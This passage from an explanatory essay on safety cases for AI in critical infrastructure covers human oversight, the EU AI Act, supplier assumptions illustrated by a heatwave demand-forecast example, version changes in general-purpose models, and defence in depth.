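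Their worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure may be worse, and so may a recommendation to skip maintenance, as the nuclear regulators' turbine example shows. Elsewhere, CISA does tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a model checks 100 machines a day, gives a false alarm in 1% of checks and meets five real faults a year, staff will see 73 false alarms for each real fault. Like the owners of the household robot, they may stop paying attention.

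An operator can therefore count human oversight as a safeguard only if it shows that people notice the model's errors in time, for instance by inserting false recommendations during exercises. Having a human in the loop was not enough in Waymo's Austin case, where a remote assistant filled that role. The nuclear regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works, and Adelard warns that the person may become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that nobody could easily have spotted.

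Some infrastructure already uses AI in this advisory role. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. The model doesn't control any equipment; engineers in the control room use its forecasts to decide how much other generation they need. If a forecast is too high, reserve power makes up the difference. If the reserve runs out, relays that measure the grid's frequency disconnect some customers, regardless of what caused the shortage.

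Google has let AI issue commands to its own data centres, though not to a public network. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by Google and DeepMind, describes a model that adjusts the cooling directly. A local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out, and staff can take back control at any time. The nuclear regulators later suggested a similar arrangement.

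### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law. It classifies AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, a safety component protects the infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without it. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. Railways come mainly under their own EU rules.

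The provider, meaning the firm that puts the AI system on the market or into service under its own name, must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. For this kind of infrastructure, it can assess its own compliance without an outside body. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

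The definition leaves a gap much like the one for home robots. A supplier may sell a demand forecast only as a way to cut costs, so it is doubtful that the forecast counts as a safety component, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a power cut. The operator's safety case still has to cover the forecast.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Safety engineers have a method for systems that several organisations build together. In a modular safety case, each organisation writes the part it knows about, and the parts meet at an agreed boundary. The car industry's ISO 26262, for example, lets a supplier develop a component without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks those assumptions later. The argument has three steps:

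1. The supplier shows that if the assumptions hold, the component has a certain property.
2. The integrator, which here is the operator, shows that the assumptions hold in this plant.
3. The operator shows that this property is enough to control the hazard.

Suppose the operator of an electricity network buys a model that forecasts demand an hour ahead. The supplier trained the model on data from temperatures between −5 and 30 °C, and guarantees that within that range, demand will exceed the forecast by more than 300 megawatts in at most one hour in 1,000. The operator keeps 300 megawatts in reserve for forecasting errors.

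Then a heatwave brings 20 hours above 30 °C. Air conditioning pushes demand 900 megawatts above the forecast, and the network is 600 megawatts short. The supplier hasn't broken its guarantee, which didn't cover such heat. Like the Mars lander's software, the model met its specification. The mistake was in the second step, where the operator should have checked the temperature.

The operator can work out how much this matters. A year has 8,760 hours, of which 8,740 were within the range. In the worst case, all 20 hot hours bring a shortage, so the limit is:

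20 + 0.001 × 8,740 ≈ 29 hours of shortage a year

If the supplier made the model ten times more reliable within its range, the limit would fall only to about 21 hours. The operator could do better by switching back to an older forecasting method, with a much larger reserve, whenever the temperature is above 30 °C. The switch requires only a thermometer and a short program, and the extra reserve is needed for only 20 hours a year.

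Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to check. For example, thousands of households might buy electric cars and charge them at midnight, when electricity is cheap. The temperature would stay within the range, but the link between temperature and demand would change. In a similar case from the joint nuclear paper, an operator takes a model that detects fires in an auxiliary building and reuses it in a room full of safety equipment. The task sounds the same, but the lighting, machinery and smoke may be different. The conclusion from ONR's sandbox was that a new use needs a new assessment, although some of what the operator has learned may carry over.

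The operator can also check the guarantee for forecasts directly, because it knows the real demand an hour later. If the guarantee is one large error in 1,000 hours, the operator should expect about 0.7 a month. Three or more in a month would occur by chance only about once in two years, so they would be good reason to investigate. The operator can't check the fire detector this way, because a well-run plant has almost no fires.

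Bloomfield and colleagues provide a pattern for the third step. Engineers often replace the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. Under this pattern, they must add a side argument that the two claims are equivalent, which means showing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Here, the supplier can prove that the forecast meets the 300-megawatt requirement, but only the operator can show that 300 megawatts is the right number.

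### Models whose makers don't know the plant

The method assumes that the supplier can say what its component is for, which the maker of a general-purpose model usually can't do. Suppose a water company sends its maintenance notes to a large language model over the internet and asks which pump to service first. The maker has never seen the pumps, so it can't guarantee how often the advice will be right or say what the notes must contain for such a guarantee to hold.

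The water company would have to write the guarantee and the assumptions itself, and then test them. The results would apply only to its own setup because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a model's behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, the documents it retrieves and the software tools it can use. Changing the company's prompt could invalidate the tests even if the model stayed the same.

Lee and colleagues' warning that a supplier may change a model without notice also applies to infrastructure operators. If the safety case says that the model gives bad advice in fewer than one case in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 error-free test cases for each new version, and can run them only if it knows the version has changed. Asking the model the same few questions every morning might reveal a large change, but probably not a small one that affects a single type of pump.

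Operators can solve part of the problem through their contracts with suppliers. ONR wants suppliers to provide secure and traceable updates, and wants operators to judge how much each change affects the earlier evidence, since not every change needs a complete retest. CISA recommends asking suppliers where they host their models, whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice.

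The simplest protection is to run a fixed copy of the model on the company's own computers, so that the supplier can't change it without the company's consent. The evidence then stays valid for longer, although the pumps and the notes can still change. The company loses automatic improvements and has to decide when to accept a new version. If it can't get a fixed copy, it should claim no safety credit for the model and not let it issue commands. The company should also be able to work for weeks without the model, because the supplier could withdraw it.

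The company also has legal reasons to be careful. Under the EU AI Act, an operator that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk safety component becomes its provider, with all the duties described above. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them. This helps, but the documentation won't cover the company's pumps. In Britain, ONR notes that a nuclear operator can pass some of the work to its suppliers but stays legally accountable. The operator therefore needs staff who can judge an AI supplier's evidence, and ONR says such skills are currently limited in the nuclear industry.

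### Can the developer's safety case serve as evidence?

Some AI developers and researchers have begun to write safety cases for the models themselves. Lee and colleagues describe several, including a template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks and a safety case for safeguards against misuse. These address harm that somebody might do with the model anywhere in the world. The water company has a different concern, that the model might confuse two pumps, which it could do even if it were incapable of a cyberattack.

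Such a safety case could support a smaller claim, such as that the model resists malicious instructions hidden in documents. If the developer has tested this, a company that feeds the model notes from many contractors could use the result, but it would have to confirm that the tests used the same version of the model and similar documents. It would also need to see the tests, and ONR warns that suppliers may resist sharing evidence they regard as intellectual property. If the company saw only a summary reporting that the model passed, it would have to trust a developer that has a product to sell and could be affected by the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about.

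Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) try to connect the two kinds of safety case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument starts with the ethical question of whether the benefits and risks are fair to the people they affect. It then covers the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, using York's SACE guidance, and finally the safety of the model. This last part follows AMLAS for a model with one task, and must also address unintended dangerous abilities if the model is general-purpose.

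This is the right order for an operator because it starts from the plant and requires of the model only what the plant needs. A developer's result about hidden instructions would fit beneath a hazard such as "staff shut down the wrong pump". But the BIG argument is a structure, so it can't supply evidence that the developer won't share or stop the developer from changing the model next month. It makes such gaps easier to see, and the operator then has to fill them with its own tests or with equipment that limits what the model can do.

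### Accidents that nobody listed

A critic could object that nuclear practice is a poor guide to AI. Reactor designers plan for a limited range of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of power, and have studied them for decades. A general-purpose model could go wrong in ways nobody has described.

Defenders of the comparison reply that engineers add layers partly because they don't expect to foresee everything. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, cite the NRC's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". They argue that layers provide a margin against events whose likelihood and effects are uncertain. In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety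 mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, but the last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

The reply is convincing for a reactor. A reactor can harm the public in only a few physical ways, nearly all of which involve overheated fuel or escaping radioactive material. Replacing a controller with AI adds new causes of such accidents but hardly any new ways for the public to be harmed. A containment building holds back radiation whether a worn valve or an AI controller caused the leak. The reply is weaker for a general-purpose model outside a plant, where nobody can identify a few routes to harm and block each one.

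The bomber also shows that layers can fail together, since a single event disabled three of the four. An AI model could do the same less noticeably if an operator used it for many jobs. Suppose one model schedules maintenance for a cooling pump, schedules it for the backup pump, and advises the control room on the condition of both. The plant's diagrams show these as separate layers, and the operator may have claimed no safety credit for the model in any of them. If the model wrongly estimates that this type of bearing lasts ten years, it will schedule too little maintenance for both pumps and report that both are fine.
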